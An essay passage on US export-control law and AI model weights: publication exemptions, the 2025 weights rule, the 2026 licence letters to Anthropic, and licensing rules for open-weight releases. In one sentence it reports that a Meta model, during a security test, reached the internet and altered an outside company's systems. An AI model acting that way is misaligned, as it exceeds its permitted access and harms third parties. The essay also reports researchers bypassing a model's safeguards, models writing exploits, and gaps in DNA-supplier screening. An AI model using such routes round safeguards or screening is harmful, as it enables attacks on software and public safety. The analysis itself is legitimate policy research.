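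Libya's case supports the same conclusion. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so secrecy had already failed. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its programme that December without having built a working enrichment plant, although years of sanctions and diplomacy also contributed.

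For biology, the nearest equivalent is the company that makes DNA to order. Someone who has a virus's published genetic sequence but no sample may have to buy the DNA. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The American government's 2024 screening framework required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

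Screening is much easier to get around than a shortage of plutonium. A buyer with private money can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. In an FBI-approved test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Bloomfield and colleagues mention another study in which researchers found and helped fix weaknesses that AI design tools had created in screening software.

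### A published method, a consultant and a supplier

Suppose the toxin company has published its method, and a foreign programme that is secretly making a biological weapon asks an American consultant for advice and an American supplier for equipment. The programme is in a country outside the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to control chemical and biological exports.

| Act | EAR licence? | Reason |
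|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the method | No | The publication rule frees the information |
| The consultant posts a general explanation online | Probably not | She is not serving any particular programme |
| The programme hires her to explain the article, and she knows its purpose | Yes | Section 744.6 covers the service, even if every fact is public |
| She answers the programme's questions for free | Almost certainly | A service need not involve a fee |
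| The supplier ships a listed fermenter | Yes | The list applies whatever the supplier knows |
| The supplier ships an unlisted pump, knowing its purpose | Yes | Section 744.4 covers ordinary goods |
| The supplier ships the pump with no reason for suspicion | Usually no | Section 744.4 depends on knowledge |
| A foreign company ships a foreign-made pump | Usually no | The EAR do not normally cover it, so its own government must act |

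BIS would refuse these licences. Even with a licence, the help would be illegal, because a separate criminal law forbids knowingly helping a foreign state or organisation to develop a biological weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. If the consultant also helped the programme fit the toxin into a warhead, she would be providing a defence service. If OFAC had listed the programme, she could not even give it accounting advice.

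Another law comes closer to regulating publication itself. It makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute that information, with the intent that it be used in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to teach a particular person while knowing that they intend to use the information that way. Prosecutors can therefore charge an author who publishes to help a terrorist, but not one who was merely careless.

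In practice the supplier is much easier to stop than the consultant, whose help may be a single telephone call. Customs officers can open a crate, and a fermenter comes with an invoice and a shipping record.

### Where the policy works and where it fails

Leaving publication free works best when causing harm also requires a scarce and traceable input. Even then, publication adds some risk. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of discovering a method and a 2% chance of getting a controlled material it needs, and faces no other obstacle. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. Publishing the method raises that to 2%. If anyone could buy the material, publication would raise the chance from 20% to 100%.

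The material controls cut the risk added by publication from 80 percentage points to 1.6. But publication makes success five times as likely with or without the controls, and 1.6 points may be too much if the weapon could kill millions of people. A government can reasonably let journals publish nuclear physics without a licence and still want to require one for the few biological methods whose inputs are easy to get.

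The policy fails where the published file is nearly the whole capability. A machine-ready gun file needs only a 3D printer and materials that hobbyists commonly buy. Code that exploits a software flaw needs only a computer and a victim who hasn't installed the patch. Customs officers have little left to find in either case. AI model weights are in between. The largest models need expensive computers, so some people propose controlling chips and cloud services instead.

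### How much protection tacit skill gives

Defenders of open publication reply that instructions are never enough. Two laboratories can follow the same protocol and get different results because only one has a technician who knows what a healthy culture looks like. The Corson panel's account of know-how supports this, and so does the history of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed.

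But lack of skill can make an attack less deadly without preventing it. The cult did make sarin, and although the batch was impure and the method of release was crude, the attack killed 13 people.

People can also hire someone with the skill. Khan's network sold Libya advice as well as parts, and a government's scientists can practise for years in its laboratories. If know-how passes mainly from person to person, the rules on consultants are the most important part of this policy, but they bind only people whom American law can reach.

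The skill a task requires can fall after publication. Commercial kits and contract laboratories do work that once took a specialist, and AI models now help novices with some computer-based biology. A protocol that was safe to publish in 2015 because few people could follow it may be more dangerous now.

The need for tacit skill gives the least protection when a machine carries out the instructions. Someone who downloads a machine-ready gun file still needs to know how to set up the machine, but that is much easier to learn than gunsmithing.

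## How US export law has treated AI model weights

AI model weights are like a machine-ready gun file in that a person who downloads them needs computers and some skill at running software, but not the skill it took to train the model. The US government has twice used the EAR to try to control advanced AI models. In January 2025 it put the unpublished weights of the largest models on the Commerce Control List, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners two models that customers used over the internet. Both controls have ended, and neither covered weights that the public could already download. But the 2026 order raised the possibility that the government could forbid a company to post its weights.

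### The January 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), deals mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, unless the weights were published.

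For a simple network, the rule counted six operations per weight for each piece of training data: two to run the model and four to adjust it. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning also counted towards the total. In some cases, a developer who trained one model on another's unpublished output also had to count the operations used to train the other model, presumably so that nobody could escape the rule by using a huge model to train a smaller one.

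A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to all but 18 allied destinations. Companies based in the United States or those 18 destinations could often use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also covered large closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on certain chips within BIS's jurisdiction.

BIS was this strict because weights are easy to copy, and a single theft might permanently give a terrorist group all of the model's capabilities. The agency placed no new restrictions on people who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

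### Why BIS left open weights out

A note to the entry excluded weights that were "published" under section 734.7(a). BIS did not legally need the note, since published weights are not subject to the EAR anyway. In the rule's preamble, the agency also gave policy reasons for not controlling them.

BIS knew of no open-weight model that had used more than 10^26 operations. It judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because closed developers kept their better methods secret. It also thought the benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Small research groups could use open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small firms had built some of the best translation software on them. Governments and independent researchers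 could also examine the models' dangers for themselves.

The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the exclusion as a judgement it might revise. It used the word "currently" and said the government would keep watching for heightened risks. It did not say that the law prevented it from requiring a licence to publish.

The result was odd in the same way as with the toxin method. A developer needed a licence, which BIS would probably refuse, to send its weights to one Brazilian company, but it needed no licence to post the same file for everyone in the world.

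### How an open release could free closed models

BIS also excluded some closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal one if a stronger model was free to download. So the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. Matching meant doing as well on a collection of widely used benchmarks.

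Suppose three companies each train a model and keep its weights secret. Model A took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, model B took 3 × 10^26 and model C took 8 × 10^26. The table shows each model's status under 4E091 as other developers publish stronger and stronger models.

| Operations needed to match the best open model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
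| 2 × 10^26 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| 5 × 10^26 | Free | Free | Controlled |

The owners of A and B did nothing to change their models' status. The note did not require the open model to be American, so a release by a Chinese laboratory could have removed controls from an American company's secret weights. The process could remove controls but not restore them, because the rule provided that the number in the left-hand column should not fall as training methods improved.

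"Free" means only that the entry did not cover the model. The weights of A and B would be unpublished and still within BIS's jurisdiction, so embargoes and the rules on weapons programmes could apply to them. The open model's weights would be outside the EAR altogether.

The exclusion made sense as BIS explained it in the preamble, which describes closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. But the entry compared the number of operations used in training, not how powerful the models were. A closed model whose developer had unusually good secret methods might be trained with fewer operations than the open model, perform much better, and still escape control. BIS had itself just explained that closed developers had such methods.

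Open releases also helped people who modified open models and kept the results secret. The modified models stayed outside the entry if the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number in the table's left-hand column if that was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.) In the table's bottom row, the allowance would have been 1.25 × 10^26 operations, more than enough to train a controlled model from scratch.

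### What became of the rule

No company ever had to comply with the control on weights. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to start following most of the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The announcement did not remove the text from the regulations, so 4E091 stayed on the list for another 18 months, though it was not in use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on chips. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions BIS removed and notes that a few of the 2025 chip provisions survive.

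Removing the entry did not put unpublished weights outside the EAR, and BIS can still send a company an is-informed letter about them.

### The letters to Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

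The dispute began when researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic reproduced the results with weaker models, including one of OpenAI's. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and it shut both models down worldwide.

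Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, will get or use the item.

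Neither ground fits the export letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer. The statute, section 4817, requires an interagency and public notice process, and four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had gone through it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of letters issued under section 744.22, but it does not obviously resolve whether the department met the requirements of section 4817.

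*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, considers this letter's breadth unprecedented.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but he kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return the company had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to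 adhere to its commitments".

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company as claiming a contractual right to use the model. The company argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

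The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. By early December there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal, so it is unclear whether the case is still active. The government could argue that the withdrawal leaves nothing to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the power to issue another such order, and American courts are often reluctant to dismiss a case when a defendant stops voluntarily but remains free to resume.

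### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a company releases a model's weights, recipients can copy them, run them offline and remove the model's safeguards. Customers of a hosted model send requests and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Anthropic was able to end everyone's access within hours on June 12, which it could not have done if customers had held the weights.

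Sending unpublished weights abroad is probably an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. There is some room for argument, because the EAR's definition of technology covers only what is required for some item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified one for Anthropic's models.

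It is much more doubtful that export controls cover hosted access, mainly because of BIS's past statements. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule also did not restrict API access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

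The deemed export rule does not help the government much either, because a customer who reads a model's answers sees neither its weights nor its code. The Harvard Law Review notes that in 2016 BIS took the view that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

The government's best reply is that access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology if customers can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But in a similar case, the EAR do not count giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

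Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Suppose a user in another country asks for a better way to make a listed toxin, and the model supplies one that nobody has published. Sending that answer abroad looks very much like an ordinary export. This theory seems sound, but it covers few answers, and a company can try to block those with filters. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that the filters do not work, which was the point it and Anthropic disagreed about.

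Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. On that reading, the letter mainly restricted foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein observes that such a control could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

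The November 2026 chip rule is consistent with the narrower view of what counts as an export. BIS was worried about Chinese companies renting computing power from data centres in other countries. It required a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that the exporter knows will rent a large amount of computing power to such companies, rather than declaring the rental itself an export. The control therefore still applies to a physical object that someone ships.

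### Whether a letter can stop weights from being posted

Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR. Weights that are already public are not, so BIS cannot use the section to restrict them. In their letter to Lutnick, the members of Congress asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities as Anthropic's and remained unrestricted. If an open-weight model did, a BIS letter under this section could not have restricted its published weights.

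By contrast, weights that a company plans to post next week are still unpublished and subject to the EAR when the letter arrives. Suppose BIS tells an American developer by letter that it needs a licence to export a model's weights to any foreign person. Can the developer lawfully post them on an open website?

On one reading it cannot, because posting would hand the weights to foreigners, which the letter forbids, and the EAR exempt only what "has been made available" to the public. The European Commission reads nearly the same words as covering only what is already public, and so does the State Department under the ITAR. Kessler's testimony gives this reading some support. He told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to keep a model from spreading if its developer skips the voluntary review that the president set up in June. But he was answering questions about hosted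 models, and he did not mention section 734.7.

On the other reading, posting the weights publishes them, and the developer needs no licence. BIS has long treated papers and websites this way. Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 gave even Anthropic a "plausible out". That seems wrong for Fable 5, since its customers never received weights they could pass on, but the argument would be good for a developer that had posted its weights.

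The history of the gun files is the best evidence for this second reading. When BIS took over those files, it accepted that anyone could free them from control by posting them, and it wrote section 734.7(c) to prevent that. It would not have needed a new clause if an export licence requirement already covered posting. There is no such clause for model weights, and an agency generally has to follow its own regulations until it amends them, which it cannot do by sending a letter to one company.

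Section 4817 complicates this a little, because it is a statute and BIS's definition of "published" is only a regulation. Congress may have given the Commerce Department enough power to control a first release. Even then, the department would have a stronger case if it used the procedure in that section and said clearly that it meant to cover publication. It would also have to defend a prior restraint on speech.

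The second reading is therefore legally stronger, but a letter would probably still stop a developer from publishing its weights. Anthropic had serious arguments against the June letter and still switched its models off the same evening. A developer that defied a letter would risk criminal penalties, while one that waited for a court ruling could still publish later if it won. Few company lawyers would advise publishing before the ruling.

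If a developer defied the letter, BIS might be able to punish it but could not undo the release. As with leaked weights, everyone else could probably share the files without a licence.

BIS could also avoid the legal dispute by quickly amending section 734.7. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule without first asking for comments, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its rules from the usual rulemaking procedure. A new clause for certain model weights could take effect on the day BIS published it. The clause would at least be public and apply to every developer, unlike a confidential letter to a single developer. Putting weights back on the Commerce Control List would not be enough, since posting them would still remove them from export control.

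Until BIS makes such a change, a company that receives a letter about a hosted model could, on the better reading of the rules, end the control by publishing the weights. Anthropic had no reason to do this, because it sells access to its models. But a developer with less to lose could escape the order this way, and anyone could then keep a permanent copy of the model, including the foreign intelligence services the order was meant to exclude.

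## Choosing a rule for open-weight model releases

Suppose an American developer has trained an AI model as capable as the best closed ones and plans to put its weights on a public website. In the developer's own tests, a version without safeguards writes working exploits for well-defended software and guides a novice through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. The government could require a licence before release, offer voluntary testing, or leave the release uncontrolled. It could also write a carve-out, like section 734.7(c) for gun files, that keeps the weights under export control even after people have downloaded them.

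### One release under four rules

Assume that a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model five months after the planned release date.

| | Release day | A month later | An equal foreign model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The developer keeps the weights private while officials decide | Officials have approved the release or gone to court to stop it | A refusal no longer keeps the ability from anyone |
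| Voluntary testing | The developer posts the weights, perhaps after weakening the model or warning software companies | Nobody can recall the copies, but defenders have had a head start | Officials can test it early only if its developer gives them access |
| No control | The developer posts the weights | Attackers and defenders are both using modified copies | Little changes |
| Carve-out | The developer needs an export licence to post, and BIS will probably refuse | If someone posted anyway, American websites must stop offering the files to foreigners, but foreign copies remain | The rule does not reach foreign websites |

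The licence and the carve-out have much the same effect on release day, but a licensing law binds only the first publisher, while a carve-out also binds everyone who reposts the files. BIS could write a carve-out itself, but a licence with proper court review needs an act of Congress.

A carve-out would also have odd results for foreign models. Nearly everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, wherever it was made, so a broadly worded carve-out would cover a copy of a Chinese model on an American server. An American website might then need a licence to send Chinese weights back to China. BIS could limit the rule to American models, but users abroad would switch to Chinese ones.

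BIS also could not let developers post a model openly for some countries but not others. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access.

### How long a refusal keeps a model scarce

Refusing an open-weight release is useful only until somebody else publishes an equal model, so its value depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) measures this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

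Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi's. If an American licensing office had refused Ergo because of its general ability, it would have protected nobody, since a stronger model was already free to download. (Ergo's hacking ability might have deserved a separate look, because Moonshot had deliberately weakened Kimi in that area.)

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

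These figures may all be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

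So refusing to release the model in the example would probably keep its hacking ability scarce for about half a year. None of these lags is specific to biology, where the lag could be quite different.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a lag of about six months as somewhat reassuring, because the companies with closed models could use it to warn everyone and prepare. The lag helps only if somebody does prepare. Suppose software companies need five months to fix the flaws that the model can exploit. If the developer publishes today, attackers have five months against unprotected targets. If officials refuse and the software companies use the delay to fix the flaws, attackers have no such period. But if the software companies wait until the Chinese model appears, attackers get the same five months, only later, and the public has lost five months of a useful model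 for nothing.

### What Chinese open-weight models can do

Moonshot offered an earlier model, Kimi K3, through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. Government testers at the UK AISI and the American CAISI used the gap to examine the model. They published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due.

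The testers tried K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

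According to The Decoder, K3 had scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. A model can evidently be near the frontier overall but well behind it in hacking, so a licence rule should depend on tests of the specific danger rather than a general score.

Open models have become much better at hacking since then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 scored 33% on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, and K3.1 Pro scored 81% three months later. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

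### Testing a model and removing dangerous data

A developer that is free to publish can still test a model for dangers first, as OpenAI did with its worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests. The trained model still fell short of the closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas.

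This is the right kind of test for open weights because it measures what users could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves on release. But it reflects the methods OpenAI had in 2025, and the weights will still be available if somebody finds a better way to train the model in 2027.

Moonshot weakened its model's hacking ability before publishing it. The company noticed that K3.1 Pro got better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody had intended this. It traced the improvement to security material in the general text and code used midway through training and in the practice tasks used later. It removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

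*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect of the removal. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It had to make the target run code of the model's choice, with the usual defences switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version failed twice as often but still solved 81.0%.

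Maier reports that Moonshot does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. The company defends the release of K3.1 Pro by saying that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking. It adds that defenders can use an open model to check old code that seldom gets a security review. These arguments are reasonable, but a closed model's owner can block suspicious customers, so even three-month-old ability becomes more dangerous when anyone can download it.

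Moonshot's comparison covered the model as released, not a copy trained further on the missing material. The best evidence on whether such training restores the missing knowledge comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

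Those models had 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many, so the result may not hold for the largest releases. Filtering probably also works less well against hacking. A model can lack particular facts about a virus and still be good at biology, but writing exploits is close to ordinary programming, which developers want the model to do well. A motivated user could also train the model on flaws disclosed after the developer chose its data. Filtering therefore looks promising as a release condition for models with dangerous biological knowledge, but weak for models that hack well.

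### Whether weights are speech

If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, and the government would need a very strong reason to refuse one. Otherwise, it would need little more than a sensible reason.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. They rely partly on the 1999 *Bernstein* opinion, which they read as protecting source code that cryptographers share with each other but not object code, which only instructs a machine. Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same line in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, between code that people use to express ideas and weights that mainly instruct computers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would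 target what the weights do, since they generally express nothing.

Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". Laws about them would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The article concedes that this is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they were careful about what they were regulating.

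The first view seems stronger for the file, because engineers don't read a trillion numbers to learn each other's ideas. But some researchers study weights to learn how models work, and for them a release is part of a scientific exchange. Under Judge Krause's approach in the New Jersey gun-file case, a court would ask who is communicating with whom and for what purpose. A university that publishes weights alongside a paper might get protection that a company distributing a product would not. A licence rule would be safer if it exempted the paper and the source code, which are much more likely to be speech than the weights.

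Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system before the courts settle whether model weights are speech. That is sensible, because a single ruling that they are could invalidate a system without those protections, perhaps after the government had relied on it for years.

The obvious protections are the *Freedman* safeguards, under which the government must decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case. Two more would suit model weights. Officials should show the developer the test results behind any refusal to allow release, in secret if necessary, so that the developer can dispute them or fix the model. The refusal should end automatically once an equally dangerous model is public.

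Regulators face legal obstacles besides constitutional protection for speech. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great importance. Mark and Scher expect this doctrine to prevent regulators from basing an approval system on older laws. They also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

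### The argument in Washington

The White House has supported open weights since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told agencies to encourage open models and left each release decision to the developer. A year later, Kimi K3 tested that support by prompting talk of restricting Chinese models. Nvidia organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which signed later. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

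Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because people who run their own models need chips. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies opposed a general ban, but Masnick, a technology writer, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers.

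Export controls on closed models also push customers towards open ones. Lawfare reports that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate. A licence rule that looked arbitrary could drive more customers to Chinese developers.

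In August the administration's new voluntary review reportedly excluded open-weight models entirely. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says it seems to cover Chinese models too. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

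MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from review. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that it would be strange to excuse the new model from the tests its predecessor would face because its weights will be public.

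The ease of removing an open model's safeguards is a reason to test it more thoroughly before release, when the developer can still change its mind. Reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did. This answers the usual objection that testing is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy responds that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, which is true but a weaker answer, because a company can watch for abuse of a closed model and cut off the customer.

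Some members of Congress want to go much further than voluntary review. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence rule in the example, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

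Evaluators inside a company would be particularly useful for open weights, because they could test a model long before its release. The liability rule could be harsh on developers that publish weights, depending on how courts treated damage done by copies that others had modified. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, they will have passed today's best closed models well before then, so Congress should write the test for danger with future models in mind.

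An American approval rule would not stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing. MacCarthy proposes making access to the American market depend on passing the review, for both foreign and domestic models, and using that as leverage for an agreement with China. This might work on a company that wants American customers, but it gives less leverage over one that publishes weights mainly to win users elsewhere.

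### Chips and cloud computing

Khawam concludes that once a model's weights are public, export controls can work only at other chokepoints. If so, the most promising ones are the chips and cloud services that people need to run a large model.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Holding them in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, far more than a home computer has. Most people who download the model will have to rent a machine or use a company that runs it for them, and either kind of supplier can check its customers. MacCarthy similarly argues that most users would get a banned model from a website such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies.

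Unlike a carve-out, these controls can target dangerous users and leave everyone else free to use the model, but they are much weaker than a licence. An attacker may need a rented machine for only a few hours, and a cloud company can't easily tell an attack from ordinary programming without reading its customers' work. A foreign government that already has chips loses nothing. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also tends to fall as developers learn to make smaller models. Just Security questions whether American policy, after most of a decade of controlling access to key technologies, still correctly identifies the chokepoints.

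Chip and cloud controls work best alongside another rule. They can make misuse less common after a release, but they do not make it safe to publish a model that could help one careful user start a pandemic.

### When each rule is the better choice

Requiring a licence before release is the best of the four rules if tests show that a model is months ahead of every public model in a specific ability that could kill many people or disable essential services, and if defenders have a plan for using the delay. The model in the example meets the first condition. A plan is realistic for its hacking ability, because software companies can fix many flaws in half a year. But half a year is too short to develop and distribute most vaccines, so refusing a licence would mainly postpone the biological danger unless the developer could remove the knowledge from the model in the meantime. Postponing the danger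 is still worthwhile if the possible harm is a pandemic.

Voluntary testing suits a model close to the best open one, when nobody yet knows whether it adds much danger and the developer is willing to listen. The burden is small, especially if the developer offers the model through its own service before posting the weights. Moonshot waited about eleven days between those steps for both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the government testers showed that even a few days can produce useful results. Because the burden is small and a voluntary test doesn't prevent anyone from publishing, the case for excluding American open-weight models from federal review is weak. If developers begin to skip the tests or publish against clear warnings, Congress would have good reason to require a licence instead.

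An open-weight release needs no control when a model that is already public equals or exceeds it in the ability that worries people. It also needs none when the danger is modest and defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Most open-weight releases probably meet one of these conditions.

A carve-out makes sense only as an emergency measure, for example after a thief or a defiant developer has posted the weights and most copies are still on a few American websites. BIS could write one quickly, and it might slow the spread for some weeks. It should expire after a fixed period, or as soon as an equal model is available abroad, because after that it would restrict American websites and researchers without keeping the model from anyone else.

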